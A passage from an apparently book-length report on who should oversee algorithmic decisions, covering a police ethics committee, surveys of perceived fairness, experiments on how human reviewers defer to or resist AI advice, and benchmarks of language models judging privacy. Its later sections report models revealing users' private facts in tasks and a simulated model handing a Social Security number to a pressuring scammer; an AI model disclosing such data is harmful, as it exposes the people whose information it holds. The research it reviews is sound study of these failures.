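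In another case, the committee helped end a project. A national team wanted to predict who would commit a violent offence with a gun or knife within two years, and reported a figure of 54% for its predictions. Committee members repeatedly said that this wasn't good enough. The team then found a coding error that meant the real figure was much lower. It shelved the project partly because of the committee's objections, though the error might have ended it anyway.

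Not all of the committee's successes were secure. In 2019 members were pleased that the reoffending model excluded people who had only been suspects or victims. Three years later an internal police evaluation recommended adding data on suspects, arguing that offender managers already used it and that it could help prevent crime. Some members worried about the presumption of innocence and about how many more people the model would label high risk. The question came up again in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). The committee, which could question and delay the change but not forbid it, asked for assurances about anyone the model might flag solely on suspect data.

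The committee also had trouble following a model into use. In July 2021 it complained that it could not judge a model's ethical effects without knowing what officers would do with the results, and interviewees said that projects often didn't return after launch. The reoffending model shows why this matters. An evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 found that it was 92% accurate overall, but that only 38% of the people it flagged as future high-harm offenders were correctly flagged. On the published figures, it would flag about 107 of every 1,000 offenders, and about 66 of those flags would be wrong. The committee received the evaluation in November 2022, but Oswald and colleagues found no record that it had commented on the drop in precision. (The first results from a rebuilt model were much better.)

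An advisory body can also acquire power that nobody formally gave it. One police interviewee complained that finished tools were going unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, even though the chief constable was supposed to decide. An informal veto like this makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision, though someone who wants stronger review may welcome it.

Outsiders can follow part of the process because the commissioner publishes most of the papers. When someone requested details of West Midlands Police's AI projects in 2025, the force referred them to those papers. But no public document systematically records whether the force followed each recommendation.

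### What the public considers fair

A committee can try to anticipate what the public would accept, but one interviewee said that some voices were missing from it. Researchers can ask people directly. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about a program that predicts reoffending to help judges with bail decisions. They asked whether it was fair to use particular information about a defendant, such as their criminal history or their friends' criminal records.

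The researchers also asked about eight properties of each kind of information:

- whether it is reliable
- whether it is relevant
- whether it is private
- whether the defendant chose it
- whether it causes reoffending
- whether using it could create a vicious cycle
- whether using it could produce unequal outcomes for different groups
- whether membership of a protected group causes it

People disagreed considerably about what was fair, but each person's answers about the eight properties predicted that person's own verdicts with more than 85% accuracy. This suggests that they reasoned in similar ways from different beliefs. For instance, two people might agree that judges shouldn't hold unchosen circumstances against a defendant, but disagree about whether people choose their friends.

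Later work supports this. Albach and Wright's *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021) extended the method to 2,157 online workers and six kinds of decision, including loans, insurance and bail. The properties largely explained disagreements in all six. In a 2022 study, Grgić-Hlača and other colleagues found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions influenced which information people considered fair. Two committees balanced by race and gender could therefore still reach different verdicts if their members differed in politics or experience.

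Like the surveys of privacy norms described earlier, these studies measure opinion better than they settle what is right. Their questions also concern familiar facts. It would be harder to ask the public about a witness that combined age, sex and capital losses, though a reviewer could check such a witness against the eight properties.

### Contesting a guess about one's own age

The person concerned knows some things that no monitor or committee does, such as whether an inference about them is true. OpenAI relied on this when it launched age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. If the system classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

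An adult whom the system had misclassified could check the account settings, start an appeal and regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. The process was designed to be quick, but users had to give up some privacy to correct a guess based on their habits, and anyone unwilling to send a selfie kept the restrictions. Estimating age from a face is also an inference.

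The burden falls on the people the system misclassifies. If it mistook 2% of 50 million adults for minors, for example, a million people would have to choose between the selfie and the restrictions. Appeals also correct only one kind of mistake, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has little reason to complain.

This is case review, so a successful appeal changes the result for only one account. The user can't use it to challenge OpenAI's decision to infer age from behaviour, or its choice of how many adults to inconvenience in order to protect more children. Still, these users were in a better position than Earnest's applicants, because they could find out what the system had inferred.

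### Who should have the authority?

**Experts.** The argument for experts is that other people can't judge what they don't understand. Few voters could have followed the dispute over Upstart's error scores, and a customer can't see how a model treats everyone else. The best reply is that expertise didn't settle that dispute. Specialists on both sides had the same results, but still had to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants, and knowing statistics doesn't entitle anyone to decide that for others. Defenders of experts can answer that someone has to work out the downsides of a choice before anyone can make it sensibly, as the monitor did for Model 2. That is a good argument for relying on experts for the findings, but a weaker one for letting them make the decision.

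**Democratic institutions.** Lending and policing rules bind people who never agreed to them, so it seems right that the people who set those rules should answer to the public. Voters can replace an attorney general or a police commissioner, but not a law firm that a company has appointed. The strongest objection is that protected attributes exist partly to protect minorities from majorities, and most voters would be unaffected by a use that harmed a small religious group. Democratic decisions can also change quickly, as they did for American lenders in 2026. Supporters can reply that minorities also won these protections in legislatures, and that courts can enforce them against a later majority, though only as long as the law remains in force and someone enforces it.

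**Individuals.** Letting individuals decide respects the differences in what they mind. One customer may be glad that a shop has guessed she is pregnant, while another may be horrified. Individuals also bear the consequences of mistakes. But a right to contest does little for someone who doesn't know about the inference, and it favours people with the time and confidence to appeal. It also can't protect one person from other people's choices. If most pregnant customers agree to let a shop study their purchases, the shop can use what it learns to recognise the ones who refused. A company could reduce that problem by asking for permission before it makes an inference, but someone other than the customer would have to check that it had stopped making inferences about people who refused.

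## How well do human reviewers judge?

A reviewer judging a flagged use may miss the problem, notice it but defer to the system, or apply a different standard from other reviewers. Each failure needs its own remedy. Better evidence may help a reviewer who overlooked a proxy, but it won't help two reviewers who disagree about whether a lender should consider family size.

Most experiments on this subject concern case review, in which a participant sees one applicant, patient or student along with a system's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Many official policies have the same scope. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some rely on staff being free to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.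 Green compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of them depend on.

Much of that research is about *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. In London, for example, police officers trusted matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. In experiments, the bias persisted even after training and instructions to verify the system's output.

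People also override good advice. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Some of the evidence is more favorable. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed. But some good results wouldn't answer Green's main objection, which is that a rule requiring human review lets an agency adopt an algorithm it doesn't trust and then blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

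### Missing the problem

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to proxy use, described in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 350 Americans online and asked them to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The participants received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay.

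Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college and so a proxy for gender. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

The charts helped people recognise the unfairness when gender was on the list, but not when the model relied on the university. Some participants invented a justification for the low scores. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who didn't, whether the bias was direct or worked through the university as a proxy for gender.

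Before a second round, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants which universities were associated with women. Learning both facts made people without charts more likely to call the model unfair, but didn't make their decisions significantly fairer. Among people with charts, the disclosures did lead to fairer decisions. This largely undid the harm the charts had caused, since people with both charts and disclosures were no fairer than people with neither.

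The participants weren't loan officers, and the disclosures always came in the second round, after people had had some practice. Still, the result is encouraging for detection software, because the participants didn't know the link between a college and gender, and a witness includes that kind of information.

People can also miss a failure that develops over many cases. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in tests. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned without prompting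 that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

In the last block of this experiment, the system was wrong every time. Few real systems fail so completely, and the experiment wasn't about unfairness. A bias that affects one applicant in 20 would be much harder to spot while reviewing cases one after another.

### Noticing it and deferring anyway

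When the model in Goyal and colleagues' experiment openly used gender, the charts made people more aware of the bias but also more likely to accept it. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". So a reviewer who recognises a problem may not correct it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people defer to a grade they can see is wrong. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had assigned the grade and the other half that an AI had.

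When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up about 1.6 points away. (The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger error, comes from a regression that puts the difference at 0.3 points.) When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. These figures suggest that having any starting grade influences teachers more than the AI label does. The direction of the error also matters, because teachers were readier to trust the AI when the grade was too harsh, which is the case that resembles a refused loan.

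Experiments on hiring have found different degrees of deference to AI advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with advice from simulated AI systems that favoured particular races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) explains that each participant saw two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people with no AI advice, or with neutral advice, chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With severely biased advice, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that the advice could sway even people who thought it was poor.

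The largest study of professionals found much weaker deference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

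About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI, which the researchers had built by leaving out gender and nationality. The researchers told both AI groups which AI they had, and warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

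The warning seems to have made little difference, because people followed the fair and discriminatory AIs equally often. Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to change whom they favoured. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

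Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fairly describes how seldom they took the AI's advice, but a reviewer who mostly ignores a biased system can still pass on some of its bias. The experiment also gave the professionals a financial reason to comply, since most would have earned more by always following either AI. The fair AI may not have been entirely fair either, because it still used income and education, which can act as proxies for the attributes it was blind to.

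Some evidence suggests that review helps. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters picked candidates from an AI's recommendations. On a measure of gender parity where higher is fairer, the recommendations scored at most 0.699, the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791, and recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813. So the reviewers removed some but not all of the AI's bias. Recruiters could also search for more candidates after reviewing the recommendations, and with those searches included, the whole process was fairer than searching without recommendations. Goyal and colleagues also found that people working with their biased model were consistently fairer than the model alone.

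### Judging by a different standard

Attentive, independent reviewers can still reach different verdicts. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. Personal preferences had about the same influence on people's choices whether they had the fair AI, another AI or no AI.

In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which more information about an applicant wouldn't have given them.

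The law may not settle which result is right. Suppose the developer of a hiring system uses a statistical measure of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an employer's reviewer isn't bound by this measure and should consider European discrimination law, which depends on context and on how judges interpret it. The developer, the reviewer and a court could therefore disagree about the right result. This also makes automation bias hard to prove, because a reviewer who accepts the system's recommendation may have deferred to it or reached the same conclusion independently.

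Reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same facts under the same rule, depending on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and had 20 people judge each item in each of two ways.

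One group didn't see the code and answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. If someone in this group said that any of the three features was present, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then identified the features that justified their answer.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, though the two methods should logically give the same results. The difference was less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. In a group of 20 people, three or four would say that a dog has a prohibited feature but not that it breaks the rule. Of the meals that people disagreed on most, 63% got significantly different results from the two methods.

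Balagopalan and colleagues checked some other explanations for the gap. Telling the factual group what the labels were for, such as judging whether clothes were suitable for an office, didn't close it. Whether people gave their verdict before or after identifying the features didn't matter either. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only describes the world incorrectly.

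The participants were online workers judging low-stakes rules, so the gap may differ in size, or even in direction, in lending or hiring. Participants gave the benefit of the doubt to the person whose outfit or dog was being judged. A cautious reviewer deciding whether a company may use a proxy could reasonably give the benefit of the doubt to the customers instead.

### How to word a flag

These experiments suggest that a flag should keep what the software found separate from the question the reviewer has to answer. Suppose a company has reviewers answer whether a step in a model predicts health, whether that step affects the output and whether health is a protected information type, then records a violation if all three answers are yes. The software has already measured the first two and the company's policy settles the third, so the reviewers never judge whether the use was appropriate,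 although it looks as though they did.

A better form would state the measurements and the relevant rule, then ask directly whether the use is acceptable under that rule. The reviewer could then name the facts that decided it. For the credit card model described earlier, an invented flag might read:

> People with several children see this advertisement less often. In our data, the number of children is associated with health (score 0.10), and this step changes the result for about 8% of people. Our policy forbids targeting by health unless the information is needed to judge creditworthiness. Is this use acceptable under the policy, and why?

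This wording states the link between family size and health, which people may not notice on their own. It also avoids words such as "violation" and "discrimination", which would give reviewers a verdict to start from, much as the teachers started from a grade. None of these studies tested the wording of flags about models, so the case for this wording is inferred from related evidence. A company could test it with little effort by sending two versions of the same flags to different reviewers.

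Once the company chooses the form's wording, it should keep that wording constant. Otherwise, a rise in rejected uses might reflect the new wording rather than a worse model.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for unfair outputs.

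In this theory, each flagged use gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. Inappropriate uses seem worse on average than acceptable ones, but the two groups overlap, because some acceptable uses look bad and some inappropriate ones look harmless. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups are in the reviewer's mind. The *criterion* is how bad a use has to seem before the reviewer stops it.

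In an invented example, software flags 200 uses, of which 20 are inappropriate. A reviewer catches 70% of the inappropriate uses and wrongly stops 10% of the other 180. That means 14 caught, six missed and 18 acceptable uses blocked. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of inappropriate uses stopped) − z(share of acceptable uses stopped)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at 0. Here d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8.

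Now suppose the same reviewer becomes more willing to object, perhaps because a regulator has just fined a competitor. The reviewer is no better at telling acceptable uses from inappropriate ones, so d′ stays at 1.8. If the reviewer's impressions of the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, catching 90% of the inappropriate uses means also stopping 30% of the acceptable ones. If the reviewer instead becomes more reluctant to object and catches only half of the inappropriate uses, about 3.5% of the acceptable ones would be stopped.

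| Reviewer | Inappropriate uses caught | Inappropriate uses missed | Acceptable uses blocked | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 14 | 6 | 18 | 88% |
| Readier to object | 18 | 2 | 54 | 72% |
| More reluctant to object | 10 | 10 | 6 | 92% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 90% |

The last column shows why a company shouldn't judge reviewers by plain accuracy. Most flagged uses in this example are acceptable, so someone who approves everything without reading it scores higher than the original reviewer. According to the online encyclopedia OECS, plain accuracy doesn't separate sensitivity from criterion.

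The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with the original criterion, the one that blocks uses more readily catches four more inappropriate uses but also blocks 36 more acceptable ones. That is worthwhile only if missing an inappropriate use is at least nine times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. It may not be for a minor advertising rule, but it could easily be for a proxy that keeps an ethnic group from getting loans. The reviewer shouldn't have to make this choice alone, since it is a matter of company policy.

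The theory also helps distinguish the three failures. Someone who can't see that a women's college stands in for gender has low sensitivity. Someone who sees the problem but trusts the system has a high criterion for disagreeing with it. The benefit of the doubt in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment also looks like a higher criterion.

The calculation depends on a standard for which uses are inappropriate, and a reviewer may not share that standard. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone who applies the theory to unfairness first has to choose a standard of fairness. In the example, a thoughtful reviewer might believe that ten of the 20 uses labeled "inappropriate" are acceptable. That reviewer would catch ten and miss ten, the same as the reluctant reviewer, but training and encouragement wouldn't help, because the reviewer disagrees with the standard used to label them.

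*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows how hard it can be to establish the correct answer for checking a reviewer's judgment, even in a single case. In its example, an AI scores job applicants from recorded interviews and may score some of them below their actual suitability. A reviewer watching the recording doesn't know an applicant's actual suitability, and the employer won't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

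### Which remedies have evidence?

**Independent first judgments.** Schlicker and colleagues found that having reviewers decide for themselves before seeing the system's advice didn't help. They asked half of their participants to classify each recording first and then, after seeing the AI's answer, to confirm or change their decision. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

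But the group's first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse. In the later blocks, the first answers were more accurate than the final ones, so people must have changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed mistakes. A company could perhaps keep the first judgment and send any case where it disagrees with the system to someone else. The experiment didn't test that, and with 24 people in each group, it isn't strong evidence against first judgments in general.

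**Seeded test cases.** A company can mix in flagged uses that it has already settled, without telling reviewers which ones they are. By comparing the reviewers' decisions with its own, it can estimate the share of inappropriate uses that they catch and the share of acceptable ones that they block. Schlicker and colleagues could measure their participants' decline only because they knew the right answers.

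Seeding is better supported as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them, which these experiments didn't test. The estimates are rough. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded problems, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the alternatives as simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. Seeding at least spreads the effort of testing over ordinary work. But it can't show that the company's answer key is right, so a company that seeds only its own past rulings will be testing whether reviewers agree with it.

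**Written reasons.** Goyal and colleagues asked participants to explain four of their ten decisions in each round, partly to make them think. Some of the explanations just repeated the model's chart. The study had no comparison group that skipped the explanations, so it can't show whether writing them helped, but it shows that written reasons aren't enough. They are more clearly useful to whoever checks the review, because a remark about a "good college" reveals a mistake that an approval alone would have hidden.

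**Second reviewers.** If two reviewers, each as accurate as the original reviewer in the table, worked independently and either could block a use, they would catch 91% of the inappropriate uses (18) and block 19% of the acceptable ones (34). A single reviewer had to block 54 acceptable uses to catch as many. But the gain depends on the two making different mistakes. If both missed the same six inappropriate uses, the second would catch nothing new.

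*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which groups reduced social bias and improved accuracy, but also a warning that close-knit groups may value consensus over accuracy. A second reviewer should therefore give a verdict before hearing the first reviewer's, and should preferably come from a different team.

Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, but the AI's errors still misled them, so lack of time can't fully explain their mistakes. However, the researchers didn't vary how long people had, and they expect time pressure to make oversight harder in real hospitals.

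*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings can reduce how much of an AI's bias people take on. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were also warned, and they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. A specific warning may work better than a general one, as the disclosure about women's colleges did, but there is little evidence for this.

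Daish and colleagues report an encouraging result for explanations. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make parole decisions under three conditions, in varying order. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, or with both the recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Their accuracy for Black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the recommendations and 11 when they also saw the chart.

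But people made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so chance differences in either direction counted as bias. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about as often as these participants were, would show average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions didn't matter. The gaps they found are still too close to those expected by chance for the study to offer much support for explanations.

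### From single cases to whole systems

A design reviewer is in a better position than most of these participants. The reviewer doesn't have to give a verdict every minute, and the witness shows what the feature is associated with and how much it matters. Reviewers should be less likely to miss that a college stands in for gender when the flag identifies the link. Deference and differing standards probably carry over more to design review, since teachers deferred even with the marked answers in front of them, and reviewers' personal values don't depend on whether they are reviewing a person or a model.

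Design mistakes also harm more people. A loan officer who wrongly follows one recommendation harms one applicant, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a branch of the model harms everyone that branch disadvantages for as long as the lender uses it.

Automation bias may also take another form, because a flag is itself automated advice. A reviewer could reject a use merely because the software flagged it, or assume that a model with no flags is fine. The worked example leaves out the second mistake because it begins with the 200 uses that the software found. One way to estimate how many uses the software missed would be to seed known proxies into models, as well as known cases into the reviewer's queue.

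Some researchers favour moving more of the work to this level anyway. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice biases, because they can monitor results across groups of patients. Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, including evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The agency would also need public approval before adopting the algorithm. This would leave the decision to those who have the relevant facts. But Green supports the proposal mainly by showing that case review fails, which is weaker evidence than a test of the alternative.

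The missing experiment would give several people the same witnesses and compare their rulings. Datta and colleagues acted as their own oracle and didn't make this comparison. The share of rulings on which people agreed could still be misleading, because two reviewers who each stopped 32 of the 200 uses at random would agree about 73% of the time.

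## Can software make the judgment as well?

Human reviewers miss problems, defer and disagree, so a company might want a language model to rule on flagged uses instead. This would fit Datta and colleagues' theory, in which the oracle can be anything that returns a ruling. But researchers have mostly tested a related skill, telling when it is appropriate to pass information on. None of the tests described here gave a model a witness and asked whether the use was acceptable, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would judge flagged uses.

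### How to ask for a verdict

PrivacyChecker, which Microsoft researchers built for AI agents, works through a single prompt. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, the model first lists each flow of information in a planned action, using the five parameters of contextual integrity, then marks each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason. In one example, an agent replying to an email is allowed to send a résumé but not a Social Security number. Companies can add their own rules, such as keeping phone numbers private.

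*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) uses a similar prompt for groups of agents that pass information among themselves. The judging model receives the text and must assess its meaning regardless of how it is labeled. It also receives a record of what the recipient has already seen, because two harmless facts can together reveal something the recipient shouldn't learn. The instructions allow the model to count an earlier disclosure against a new one, but not to use it as justification.

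A company could ask a model to judge a flag in much the same way. For the credit card advertisement in the last section, the prompt would include the setting (a lender advertising cards), the parties (the lender and the people who might see the ad), the attribute (health) and the purpose (finding likely customers). It would also include the witness and its scores, followed by a request for a verdict and reasons.

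The verdict's value depends on the question the company asked. If it asked what most customers would think of the use, the verdict is a prediction, which the company could check with a survey. If it asked whether the use breaks its policy against targeting by health, the verdict is an interpretation of a written rule, which the policy's author could check. The two answers can differ, since customers may not mind a use that the policy forbids.

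Neither answer stops an advertisement until someone with the power to change the system acts on it. A company could give the model that power by making its verdicts take effect automatically. Accuracy alone wouldn't justify this, just as predicting every voter's opinion perfectly wouldn't make someone an elected official.

### What the tests found

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time in ConfAIde, an early test from 2023. CI-Bench followed in 2024 with 44,000 synthetic dialogues. According to *IDP-Bench*, models in that test could grasp a setting but struggled when a conversation covered several topics or moved between settings. PrivacyLens, also from 2024, gave models tasks such as writing an email, so that researchers could compare how a model judged a disclosure with what it did. *MPCI-Bench*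 (2026) describes a wider move in this research from written stories to realistic tasks.

Realistic tasks were harder. Microsoft's researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a general instruction to be discreet and tested it on tasks that used two tools. Its leak rate was 17.4% in the original PrivacyLens and 24.3% in a live version with tools such as Gmail. PrivacyChecker cut these rates to 7.3% and 6.7%. PrivacyChecker helped less when the live tasks used three tools, cutting the rate from 28.6% to 16.7%. Asking a model for an explicit verdict on each flow therefore seems to work better than asking it to be careful, but many leaks remain.

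CIMemories tests how models behave when they remember a lot about a user. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people, with an average of 147 recorded facts each, and gave models about 45 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan. For each task, the model saw all the person's facts and wrote a message to someone. Mild hypertension, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor about a physical exam but not in one to a financial adviser.

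| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column is a strict measure. Each model tried every task five times, and a fact counts as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in any one message would have an 87% chance of leaking somewhere in 200 messages. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

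The models' inconsistency is more troubling for anyone who wants them to make rulings. Over 40 tasks, GPT-5 leaked 9.6% of the facts with one try per task and 25.1% with five, because it revealed different facts on different tries at the same prompt. Models could usually tell which area of life was relevant, such as finance, but not which financial details the recipient needed. Telling them to protect privacy made them share either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

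GPT-5 also produced the benchmark's labels. Mireshghallah and colleagues had it play three characters based on Alan Westin's privacy surveys: one who guards privacy closely, one who is pragmatic and one who is unconcerned. It judged every combination of fact and task ten times as each character, and the researchers kept a label only if all thirty answers agreed. So when GPT-5 wrote letters, it leaked facts that it had ruled out every time as a judge. This is a good reason to run the judgment as a separate step, as PrivacyChecker does. The labeling method also means that the benchmark measures agreement with GPT-5, and only on easy cases.

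*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the published data lack labels for a large share of the cases, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the unlabelled cases may be the contested ones that Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left unlabelled.

A judge also has to cope with people who want a particular answer. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had language models play both a person with private information and someone trying to get it. In one setting, the information was an online shopper's home address, and the researchers varied whether the situation called for the address and whether the person asking was entitled to it.

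Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld the information when nothing in the conversation called for it, such as when another shopper asked for the address during a chat about laptops. It always shared the information when that was appropriate, such as when the delivery team asked after a purchase. It did worse when the need was real but the wrong person asked, such as someone in the retailer's marketing team. In another conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer told a woman that her case review required her Social Security number. She asked him to prove who he was, but gave him the number after he warned that delay threatened her status.

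The models in this study played ordinary people, some of whom the researchers had made trusting, so the results don't directly measure how well a model would review a company's plans. But they do suggest that a model might fail to notice when a real business need doesn't justify a particular use. This is worth testing, because a product team that wants approval will describe such a need.

### Training a model to judge

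Researchers have also tried to build the judgment into the model. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used about 700 synthetic examples. They first prompted a model to work out which facts a task required and which it should withhold. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing the task with appropriate information and penalise it for disclosing anything else.

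On PrivacyLens, Qwen2.5-14B's leak rate fell from 52.9% to 42.8% with the prompt and to 33.9% after the training. For Mistral-7B, the prompt cut the leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8% but also lowered its helpfulness score from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3, because the model withheld information the task needed. Training restored its helpfulness and kept the leak rate at 31.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked least to begin with, did not improve. Its leak rate was 18.2% originally, 21.3% with the prompt and 18.5% after training.

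*It Takes Two* (2026) reports better results on CIMemories with a different training method. Over 48 tasks, a small Qwen3 model leaked about 26% of the facts without special training, 21% with Lan et al.'s method and under 5% with the new one.

Such gains may not last. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary further training can damage a model's ability to judge what is appropriate. A model trained to be more helpful may, for instance, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that relied on a model's judgments would therefore have to retest it after every update, including updates unrelated to privacy.

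### Do the tests measure norms?

The sharpest criticism of this research comes from Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*. Yan Shvartzshnaider also worked on the surveys and the glossary described earlier. The two authors checked nine works, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench, against four basic commitments of contextual integrity:

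- Privacy means that information flows appropriately. Only CI-Bench fully adopted this definition. The others measured something else, such as leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of a regulation.
- Appropriate flows follow the norms of a social setting. None of the nine works met this standard, because all of them used a substitute for norms, such as laws or people's stated preferences.
- A description of a flow needs all five parameters. Seven works met this standard.
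- Someone has to evaluate whether a norm, or a breach of it, is legitimate. None of the works did this.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give an example of why a law is a poor substitute. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Preferences can also mislead, since patients may object to the kind of disease reporting discussed earlier.

The benchmarks' makers have a partial defence. Several deliberately chose not to assess whether norms were legitimate, and CI-Bench's makers, some of whom did the labelling themselves, acknowledged that their labels might not reflect norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier work is still useful and that parts of the theory can serve narrower aims, such as finding out what people prefer. They object when researchers then claim to have measured privacy as the theory defines it. The defence is enough for a researcher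 comparing two models, but not for a company that wants to cite a benchmark score as grounds for replacing its reviewers.

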